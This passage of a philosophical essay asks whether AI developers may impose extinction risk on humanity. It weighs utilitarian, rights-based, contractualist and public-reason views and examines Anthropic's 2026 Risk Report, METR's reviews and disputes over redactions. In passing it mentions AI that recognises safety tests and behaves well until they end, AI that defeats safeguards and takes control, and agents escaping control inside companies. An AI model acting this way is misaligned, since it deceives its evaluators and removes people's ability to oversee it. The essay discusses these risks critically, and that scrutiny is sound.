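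Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that "the disagreement was never about the facts". That is mostly right. Coxon and Amodei both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether a company that believes this may keep building it, although Amodei also believes that others would build it without him.

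Critics have questioned Coxon's authority. Geudens (2026) notes in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, didn't specialise in safety, and never explained how very powerful AI would come to kill everybody. The last point is a fair criticism of his posts, but it concerns the size of the danger, not whether anyone may impose it. People who suspected a marketing stunt had weaker grounds. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

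Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* gives the simplest response in its title. Mowshowitz is slightly less strict, writing that someone who helps build a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. The imaginary developer that puts the added risk at 1% thinks it has one, because it estimates that building lowers the total risk from 5% to about 3.5%.

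### If only the total counts

On the simplest view, an act is permissible if it does more good than harm when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Suppose every catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. By the developer's figures, its AI would, in expectation, kill 80 million people and save about 200 million from other catastrophes. If those figures are right and the only alternative is never to build, then on this view the developer may build without anyone's agreement.

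According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, many people object to this view because its best-known form, utilitarianism, makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for some advantage and imposing that risk on someone else. Utilitarianism therefore judges a developer that risks eight billion other people's lives in the same way as a mountaineer who risks her own.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2%, because so many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström (2025) discusses the idea in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* but declines to name his own figure. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although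 he doubts that such calculations should settle the matter when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. A Faust parameter is a reasonable way to describe the risk Aaronson would accept for himself, but it does not obviously entitle him to impose that risk on a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarian reasoning is dangerously common inside AI companies. He criticises total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and gives no special weight to humans. If machines could feel far more pleasure than people do, a total utilitarian might want to fill the universe with them. Hendrycks accepts that the utilitarians at these companies may not want humanity to die out, but he thinks some would risk it to keep such a future possible, for example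 by releasing AI able to take control from a public that had voted to limit it.

His evidence is thin. He relies mainly on personal ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Such ties are weak evidence of what risks the staff would impose. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate rather than a survey result.

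Defenders of impartiality reply that a moral theory can be right even when people hate its conclusions, as slave owners would have hated being told to free their slaves. They also object to Hendrycks's alternative, "eigenism", in which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. On that theory, a developer in San Francisco could apparently give less weight to the life of a nurse in Nairobi, so it seems poorly suited to protecting her from the risks the developer takes.

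Utilitarianism doesn't always favour haste. Bostrom notes that if possible future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. His 2026 case for moving quickly comes from counting only people already alive. Hendrycks's criticism therefore applies best to utilitarians who think that happy machines would make up for the loss of humanity. His argument that a small group shouldn't be allowed to gamble with civilisation is better, because it holds whatever moral theory the group believes.

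### A right not to be put at risk

On a rights view, a developer has no right to risk other people's lives, however good the odds. The philosopher David McCarthy has argued that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, explains that a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options she would otherwise have had. A dangerous AI system would do this to everyone, since nobody could move out of its reach.

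The developer can't justify imposing the risk by pointing out that it saves more people than it endangers. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, although more people would survive. But the comparison is imperfect, because the surgeon sacrifices one person for others, whereas the developer endangers and protects the same eight billion people.

It is also hard to say how large a risk must be before it violates anyone's rights. *Risk Ethics* recounts that Robert Nozick, himself a leading rights theorist, raised this question. If every risk violates rights, nobody may cross a street. Häggström points out that crossing one carries a minute chance of setting off a global disaster, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. In the week that Coxon resigned, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety (Fortune,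 2026), which would forbid any risk if taken literally.

If only risks above a fixed limit count, people can divide a large risk into smaller ones that each fall below it. Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit separately to each new AI model, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

Rights theorists can avoid these difficulties by holding that other considerations sometimes override the right. Consent is the clearest example, and compensation might be another. Drivers carry insurance to compensate the people they injure. After an extinction there would be nobody left to pay or be paid, so a developer would have to compensate people in advance for the risk itself. If we value each life at only $1 million, compensation for a 1% risk of extinction would be $10,000 a person, or $80 trillion for everyone, which is more than half of what the world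 produces in a year.

The developer may reply that it has already compensated people for the risk by reducing the danger from war and disease. This is a serious answer if its estimates are right. But the other four developers calculate that people would still be worse off, and someone who owes compensation doesn't normally get to decide alone that it is enough.

### What each person could reasonably reject

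Under contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong unless it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People's objections are compared one at a time instead of being added together, so a great many small benefits can't outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison. Johann Frick and others compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, an approach called ex ante contractualism. If the 1% estimate is correct, building seems to pass this test, because it lowers the total risk for everyone.

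Yet lowering the risk to humanity may not lower it for every person. Suppose the 5% risk from other sources is spread evenly over a century, and AI either kills everyone at once or immediately halves that risk. The table shows a person's chance of dying in a catastrophe during the rest of her natural life.

| Years she has left | If nobody builds | If the developer at 1% builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
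| 40 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 3% |

Building the AI more than doubles this risk for someone with ten years left to live, because she would bear all the danger from AI but miss most of its protection against other risks. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so building it would put a large share of them at greater risk. They could reasonably reject the claim that AI lowers humanity's net risk as a reason for exposing them, even if the claim is true. The developer would have to offer them some other benefit, such as cures, which matter most to the old and the sick.

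Other contractualists, who hold the ex post version of the view, look at what actually happens to people. Everyone might welcome a vaccine that prevents a mild fever but kills one person in a million. On this view, though, once the vaccine has killed someone, her objection to it is stronger than anyone else's objection to having a fever. Critics reply that, applied strictly, this reasoning would forbid almost all ordinary activity, since nearly everything people do endangers somebody a little.

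Extinction is unusual because nobody survives at anyone else's expense. If AI kills everyone, each person has the strongest possible objection to the decision to build it, but the objection to not building it is equally strong if everyone dies in a pandemic that AI would have prevented. Choosing between these objections requires comparing the probabilities of the two outcomes, so if the estimate of 1% is right, the ex post version doesn't clearly imply that the developer is wrong to build.

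Contractualism offers a better objection to the developer, because it assesses general principles and not just single acts. The developer relies on the principle that anyone who sincerely believes building would lower the total risk may go ahead. Because of the unilateralist's curse, several parties following a rule like this will start harmful projects far more often than if they decided by majority vote. A person could reasonably reject the principle for that reason, even while admitting that the developer was right this time.

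### Why people may drive and fly

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over a lifetime. Drivers together impose about as much risk on each person as the developer would if its risk were 1%. Each journey adds very little to the total, but low odds can't fully explain why driving is permitted.

Part of the explanation is that most people who face danger from cars also benefit from road transport, and many impose the same risk on others by driving. There are speed limits, licences and courts, and voters can change the rules if too many people die. After each crash, nearly everyone in society is still alive to learn from it. People can't avoid traffic entirely, but they can usually reduce their exposure. Air passengers choose to fly. People on the ground don't choose to have aircraft overhead, but their risk is tiny.

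AI has some of these features. The nurse in Nairobi might well benefit from new medicines. But she can't expose the developer to a comparable danger, she has had no part in making the rules it follows, and she can't reduce her exposure by refusing to use its products. Extinction would leave nobody to improve the rules afterwards. A rights theorist might accept a risk that is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person, but one company's decision is not such a system.

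Häggström gives a more extreme driving example, in which a taxi is approaching a bridge that has begun to lift and the driver asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that any sane passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asked, and the AI companies have not.

He admits that AI could bring far greater benefits than a slightly quicker taxi ride, so the example doesn't settle whether humanity should agree to the risk. It does suggest that passengers who get into a taxi accept the ordinary risks of the road, and that a driver who wants to take an extraordinary risk has to ask them.

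### Risky surgery

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery is the strongest defence of imposing the risk. The people AI would endanger are already going to die, and the same technology might save them, so a developer that launches it isn't using them for someone else's benefit.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom calculates how long the wait should be. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death now, *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and *g* the rate at which safety research reduces the danger from AI. In his basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when that danger has fallen to

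(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*)

He applies this to the average person, but we can also apply it to people of different ages. If the danger is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year, *g* is about 0.22.

| Years a person has left without AI | Highest AI risk worth accepting | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | now |
| 40 | 10% | in about 3 years |
| 60 | 7% | in about 5 years |

Surgeons can operate on one patient today and another in five years, but an AI launch exposes everyone to the risk at once. Launching now would force a 20% risk on a young adult who would be better off waiting until it fell to 7%, but after a five-year wait, nearly 40% of people who now have a life expectancy of ten years would already have died.

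Bostrom could fairly reply that refusing to build AI also leaves some people with a risk they would not have chosen. A sick old man who wants AI built can object to a ban. But a developer that holds back hasn't put him at risk, because it didn't cause his illness. His objection is stronger against a government that forcibly stops a willing developer.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He also thinks the paper misjudges what people want, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, and some seriously ill people would surely disagree. But Bostrom concedes that people may care about future generations or their grandchildren as well as their own survival, and his models mostly leave this out. He also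 says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Surgeons normally need the patient's consent, but if an unconscious patient will bleed to death within the hour, they operate on the assumption that he would agree. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and a developer might appeal to it because humanity can't give a single answer. But the emergency exception applies only when nobody can ask the patient, waiting would be disastrous, and the patient hasn't already refused. Most people who would die without AI have years left in which somebody could ask them, and some have already said no.

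### What consent could mean for billions of people

If the developer needed every person's agreement, it could never build its AI. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people, any one of whom could block the project. Häggström accepts that such a rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than everyone's agreement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals with no right to opt out.

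Häggström instead asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. This would be far better than not asking. But outvoted people haven't consented, any more than a patient consents to an operation because the rest of the ward voted for it. If a majority may bind them, it must have the authority to decide, and that authority needs a separate argument.

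People also have to know what risk they are agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient that 3% of people die during an operation, because many others have had it, but the five developers would each give the public a different figure. Someone who agrees to a 1% risk hasn't agreed to a 25% risk, so a developer that reports only its own estimate hasn't obtained informed consent, even from people who say yes. It would at least have to disclose that other developers disagree, and preferably let outsiders examine the evidence.

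Using today's AI doesn't count as agreement either. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts that product, not the danger from a much more powerful successor. Avoiding the chatbot would not have protected her from that danger, so her use of it isn't evidence of whether she accepts it.

A developer could try to work out what people would accept if they were well informed and thought carefully, but it will tend to imagine people who share its own values. Someone convinced that a longer life is what matters could dismiss every refusal as confusion about what people really want. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but a high chance of killing the people it is supposed to help is far beyond what he considers acceptable.

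People not yet born can't agree to a risk, and moral theories differ sharply on how much they matter. If possible future lives count fully, the expected loss from extinction can easily be more than a million times greater than if only present people count, so even a tiny increase in the total risk becomes very hard to justify. The case for a decision that really does lower the total risk becomes correspondingly stronger, because it gives more of those people the chance to exist.

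Contractualism gives much less weight to people who may never exist. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that the theory requires us to justify our acts to actual people, so those we know to exist take priority. If AI kills everyone next year, the children who would have been born in 2040 will never exist and so cannot object. But if AI leaves humanity alive under a permanent dictatorship, those children will live under it and have a very strong objection. No developer can ask them beforehand, so somebody else would have to represent their interests.

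## Whether a private estimate can justify a risk to everyone

If a developer can't get everyone's consent, it may still owe them a justification. A judge can't send a man to prison on a strong feeling that he is guilty, even if her feelings are usually right. She has to give reasons that he and everyone else can examine. A developer that exposes humanity to a risk because of its own estimate may have to do the same, however good the estimate is.

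### Public reason

The philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a state can fairly rule people who will never agree about religion or morality. He thought such disagreement was normal among free people who reason carefully. Evidence is complex and conflicting, people weigh it differently, many concepts are vague, and each person's experience shapes their judgement. Rawls called these the burdens of judgement.

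Rawls argued that because the state forces everyone to obey, it should settle fundamental questions by reasons citizens could accept despite their different outlooks, a requirement known as public reason. It allows appeals to shared political values, common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". It excludes religious doctrines, and even elaborate economic theories if they are in dispute. Estimates of the danger from AI are more disputed than most of economics, so on a strict reading no developer could rely on one, whether it is 1% or 25%.

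Jonathan Quong defends a consensus version of public reason in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), in which reasonable citizens must share the reasons offered but need not agree about what follows from them. Two people who both value free speech and public safety may disagree about a particular law, and each can still see the other's position as justified. Someone who appeals to scripture doesn't offer an unbeliever a shared reason. The developers whose estimates are 1% and 25% both want humanity to survive and disagree mainly about facts, so Quong's version is easier for a builder to satisfy than it first appears, though not for one who would be content for machines to replace us.

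Gerald Gaus defends a convergence version in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), in which people needn't share any reasons, but each must have a sufficient reason of her own to accept a rule. A dying man might accept advanced AI for its cures, and a young woman because she thinks it lowers the risk over her lifetime. But one person with a good reason to object can defeat a proposal. Gaus softens this by asking only whether a person would prefer the proposed rule to having no common rule, so she can't defeat it just because she would have liked a different one. Even so, a healthy twenty-year-old who puts the added risk at 8% has good reason to reject a rule that allows the developer, who puts it at 1%, to build.

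### Whether companies owe public reasons

Rawls applied his requirement of public reason to judges, legislators, officials and candidates, and to citizens voting on fundamental matters. He let churches, universities and other associations follow their own reasons, and would presumably have said the same of companies. A company that launches an AI system doesn't command anyone, and people don't generally expect businesses to justify their products to people of every faith.

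But Rawls also explained why an association's power is less troubling than a government's: a believer can leave her church without having to leave the country. Nobody could escape a global AI catastrophe, even by moving to another country. A developer that decides whether eight billion people face one is settling a question at least as fundamental as those Rawls had in mind. Its power over them is comparable to a state's, even though it exposes them to danger rather than giving them orders.

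Companies can reasonably reply that a chemical plant also endangers neighbours who can't easily move, yet we ask its owners to comply with a safety standard, not to persuade each neighbour. The legislature sets that standard and owes the public reasons for it. This division of labour lets companies innovate without debating political philosophy before each decision.

Obeying the law is enough justification when the law has dealt with the question. A legislature that set a limit on the permissible risk of extinction would have justified risks within that limit, at least to its own citizens. The American state laws on frontier AI leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, so obeying them no more justifies that decision than obeying the speed limit justifies a journey. Until the law decides, whoever makes the choice has a duty to give reasons for it. Compliance is enough for most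 of what AI companies do, such as choosing a chatbot's tone.

### What an estimate is made of

A developer that announces "1%" has combined several things that differ greatly in how well they could serve as public reasons.

Part of the estimate rests on evidence that anyone can check, such as published experiments and the behaviour of released models. This evidence is the best basis for a public justification, but it may be unrepresentative, because companies often have not yet released their most capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that AI progress had made a single jump and then continued at its old rate, but that unreleased models rule this out.

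Evidence that a developer keeps secret can't persuade people who aren't allowed to see it. It may still be excellent evidence, and the developer can have good reasons for keeping it secret. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text from a risk report if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Everyone at risk can accept the first reason, since nobody is safer if terrorists can read instructions for a weapon. The second requires weighing the public's benefit against the company's loss, and the company made that judgment itself, although it asked reviewers to comment.

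Some of the estimate is judgement that nobody can fully write down. An engineer who has trained many models may sense that something is wrong with one before she can explain why. We trust this sort of judgement in a doctor or a weather forecaster because we can count how often they have been right, even when we can't see their reasoning. No one has a record of predicting human extinction, and a good record on other AI forecasts is only weak support for a claim about an event that has never happened.

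The estimate may also depend on value judgments. The developer has to decide whether permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe, how much future generations matter, and how large a risk to survival it would accept for greater prosperity. Almost everyone values survival and prosperity, and Rawls himself thought each generation owed something to later ones, but people would trade these values off at different rates. A developer can explain its rate openly, but more data won't show that the rate is correct, and the developer has no special expertise in choosing it.

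### The same evidence and a tenfold disagreement

Two honest people who have read the same research can still reach estimates of the danger from a very capable AI that differ by a factor of ten. Each might divide the danger into four steps and estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Worried person | Calmer person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has goals its makers didn't intend | 80% | 45% |
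| Tests fail to reveal this in time | 50% | 28% |
| The AI defeats the safeguards and takes control | 50% | 28% |
| Humanity can't recover | 50% | 28% |
| All four happen | 10% | 1% |

Their figures differ by less than a factor of two at every step, and it would be hard to call either person unreasonable about any of them. But the differences multiply, so one person would build at a limit of 2.6% and the other would not.

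Two people can also disagree because they started with different estimates. Suppose one begins with a 20% chance that the AI is dangerous, thinking of how humans displaced less intelligent animals, and the other begins with 2%, thinking of past technologies that people feared too much. Both then see a test result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, the odds of danger halve for both, from 1:4 to 1:8 and from 1:49 to 1:98, so their estimates fall to about 11% and 1%. However many results they share, the first person's odds of danger will remain about twelve times the second's, as long as they agree about what each result shows.

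Strong enough evidence would still bring both estimates below 2.6%. The first person would need test results that a safe system is between nine and ten times as likely to produce as a dangerous one. Evidence that strong is hard to get from a safety test, because a dangerous system that recognises the test may behave well until it is over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

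Therefore, the calmer person can't tell the worried one that she has overlooked the evidence. But if he shows her his four figures and his starting point, rather than just "1%", they can at least see where they disagree.

### What Anthropic published in August 2026

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, comes closer to such an account than a bare percentage would. It breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, such as that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, and discusses how each claim could be wrong.

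Anthropic also disclosed unflattering facts that a developer looking only for reassurance would have left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in a safeguard meant to stop models helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and revealed a model that it had no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because the company chose to reveal alarming facts it could have kept to itself.

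However, the report has two weaknesses as a public justification for building advanced AI. First, it grades its main claims in words, and "low" could mean 1% or 0.01%. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a developer that expected AI to remove a tenth of the other dangers would have to keep the risk it added below 0.5%, so "low" could describe a risk above or below the limit. Second, the report assesses only dangers that AI creates: misaligned systems, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Even a flawless assessment of these would supply only one of the three numbers in the net-risk claim. Nobody has published a comparable report on how much AI would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

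The published wording mattered most for automated research. If AI speeds up the work of building its successors, developers and governments have less time to notice a danger and respond. Anthropic rated the resulting risk "low", but with less conviction than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models, according to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company as saying that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed.

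*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private version read by METR, the outside evaluator. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

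The public statement was true and matched the company's best guess. But a reader who hears "not yet a factor of two" will probably imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and won't guess that the company thinks it may have passed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public had to wait twelve weeks to learn this. If the rate of progress had doubled, that wait would have covered about five and a half months of progress at the old rate.

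A conclusion can be right even when the published case for it is poor. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the claim, but only because further evidence had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, which relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Public reason requires more than a correct conclusion, because the people at risk have no way of knowing that it is correct.

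### Whether a trusted outsider can replace publication

Some evidence will have to stay secret, so perhaps someone trustworthy could inspect it on everyone's behalf. Drug regulators already do this with manufacturers' trade secrets. The public never sees that evidence but has reasons to trust the regulators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR took no payment and concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed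 that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the work down. The company said its purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". People who fear an AI race should take that reason seriously, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

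A British parliamentary committee has since tested Anthropic's stated reason. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf to give the committee the full version, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. The company's reason doesn't easily answer his request, because members of parliament who keep a document secret don't accelerate anyone. If Anthropic objected that committees leak, it would have to argue that a leak would be worse than leaving a legislature to judge the danger without the evidence.

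METR's assessment is still worth far more than Anthropic's word. Anthropic could not stop METR from saying that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered. But the company kept a good deal of control. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, had to rely solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't change the review's conclusions, but readers would not have known about a review that the company had blocked.

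The developer can also choose its examiners. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI safety institute. In the United States, a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents, such as whether anyone had warned it beforehand. A check can replace publication only if the people at risk, or someone accountable to them, can choose the checker and the questions.

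Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the evaluators said they had noted any important evidence that was missing. But that report was about AI agents escaping control inside the companies, which one can probably discuss without revealing how to train a better model.

Even an ideal inspector can replace only part of a public justification. She can confirm that secret evidence exists and describe what it supports, but interpreting it still requires judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that its own team was not unanimous, so publishing everything would have narrowed the disagreement without ending it. The inspector's opinion on how much risk to survival is worth taking for a cure for cancer also counts for no more than anyone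 else's.

An inspector who can only report also leaves the decision with the developer. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a single developer mistakenly undertakes an initiative worth −1 about 16% of the time. If the initiative also needed approval from an equally accurate inspector, the chance would fall to 2.5% with independent errors, or to about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the inspector can only publish her doubts, the chance stays at 16% unless the developer chooses to listen.

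### Whether any choice could pass

Public reason, the requirement that a policy be justified by reasons every reasonable person could accept, may be too demanding. Worried people can reject building AI, people who are ill or more optimistic can reject a ban, and nobody can prove either side wrong. Humanity must still either build AI or not, so a requirement that rules out both options is useless for choosing between them.

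The two options are not quite symmetrical. A developer that holds back exercises no power over anybody, but a government that bans AI uses force, so it must justify the ban to the developer and to patients who hoped for a cure. The objection therefore applies fully to a ban. It applies less to a short delay while people decide, because a delay keeps both options open for nearly everyone, though not for those who die in the meantime.

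The better reply is that public reason governs how people decide without having to determine the answer. Rawls expected citizens to still disagree after exchanging public reasons. In his view, they should then vote for the balance of shared values they sincerely think best, and the losers can accept the result as legitimate without thinking it right. Either building or waiting could then be justified to people who disagree, provided they had the evidence, heard reasons they could assess and had a fair part in the decision.

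People also disagree about procedures, including who should vote and how large a majority should be necessary, so choosing a procedure could raise the same difficulty. The difficulty is milder there, because people on both sides can tolerate many of the procedures, and hardly anyone can tolerate some of the others. Rawls thought that those who propose terms to others must believe the others could, as equals, accept those terms. A developer that builds on its own estimate is proposing that whoever is most confident should decide for everyone. The developer would not accept this if a rival with an estimate of 0.1% claimed the same right to launch a system that the developer considered reckless.

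## Who could have the authority to accept the risk

Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. He was explaining why OpenAI's approach to safeguards differs from Anthropic's, not defending a risk of extinction. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This objection is stronger when the risk is human extinction.

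An institution has legitimacy if it has the right to make decisions that bind even the people who disagree with them. Having that right is different from being correct, since a parliament can legitimately pass a foolish law. The developer who estimates the risk at 1% could be correct and still have no right to accept that risk for anyone else.

### Four tests

The oldest test is consent, which gives an institution authority only over those who have agreed to it. Nobody could get eight billion people to agree, but the world's governments, which number fewer than 200, can sign a treaty. A government's signature is a poor substitute for its people's consent, especially where people can't vote their government out. Treaties also normally bind only the states that join them, so a country with a frontier developer can escape the rules by not signing.

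In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. Including only the people it actually affects would be circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin concludes that nearly everyone in the world should have a say in nearly everything. That conclusion is right for a decision that might kill everybody, though it sounds absurd for one about a town's bus routes.

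Joseph Raz's test for legitimate authority, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is whether people do better by their own reasons when they obey the authority than when they rely on their own judgement. An authority over AI developers could pass this test without being very wise. If initiatives are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, one authority as accurate as a single developer gets better results on average than five developers who can each act alone. Its errors would have to be about 1.8 times as large as a developer's for it to do as badly as the five. Developers who want what is best for humanity therefore have good reason to obey even a mediocre regulator, as long as it covers all of them.

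But this only explains why developers should obey an order to stop. It doesn't show that the regulator may accept the risk of a launch on other people's behalf. A nurse in Nairobi receives no order to obey. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a gamble with her life could be one of them.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, sets out standards of legitimacy for bodies like the World Trade Organization. Buchanan and Keohane accept that full global democracy is out of reach for now and propose less demanding standards. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives and pursue the goals it professes. It must also be open enough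 for outsiders to check its work and challenge its terms.

| Who decides | Consent | Say for those affected | Raz's test | Buchanan and Keohane's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's board | investors and staff only | almost none | fails while other companies decide for themselves | fails; outsiders can't hold it to account |
| The US government | its own citizens, indirectly | about 4% of humanity | passes for American developers only | weak; foreigners can't hold it to account |
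| The United States and China | two governments | about a fifth of humanity, many without a free vote | strong if the two control nearly all frontier developers | weak unless other states can inspect and object |
| A treaty body or the UN | most governments | nearly everyone, but only through governments | depends on its expertise and reach | the best fit, if it is open and effective |
| A citizens' assembly | only its members | a sample of everyone | good on values, poor on technical questions | depends on who organises it |

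### The electorate problem

Bostrom and colleagues ask a developer to imagine a vote among everyone able to act. That vote would leave out people who can't build AI but whose survival would depend on the result.

It also leaves out those who chose not to acquire the ability. Of the twenty groups imagined earlier, seventeen decided that an AI project would be harmful and never started one. The other three would vote unanimously in favour, but all twenty together would vote 17 to 3 against.

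This rule would also punish restraint. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them around 1990. If only nuclear powers could vote on nuclear policy, South Africa would have lost its vote by disarming and could have regained it only by building another bomb. Likewise, a government worried about AI would have to fund a frontier developer to get a say, which would add one more party able to act alone.

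People can have a say in how much AI risk is acceptable without technical knowledge, because they can still say what risk they would accept for themselves and their children. Estimating the risk is a job for experts. Most people know very little about AI, so a worldwide vote would be a bad way to find out whether *a* is 1% or 8%.

Future people can't vote, and if each of them counted as much as a living person, they might outnumber the living so heavily that the living had no influence. Some governments have appointed a spokesperson for them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' plans but can't block them. Hungary created a similar office in 2008 and ended its independence within four years. Such a spokesperson could be useful in a decision about AI, but would first have to decide how much weight to give people who will never exist if humanity dies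 out.

### A company's board

A company's board has the best information about the company's own systems and can cancel a training run the same day. Its main weakness is that it answers to investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must also consider the people materially affected by the company's conduct. But under the law of Delaware, where most such companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

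OpenAI tried a stronger arrangement, in which a non-profit board controlled the company and the charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. The dispute may have had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it showed that a board with the legal power to stop a company's leader can still be unable to use it if staff and investors object.

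Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's prospectus warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could read the warning and decide not to buy, a protection that other people lack because they face the same risk whatever they decide.

### One national government

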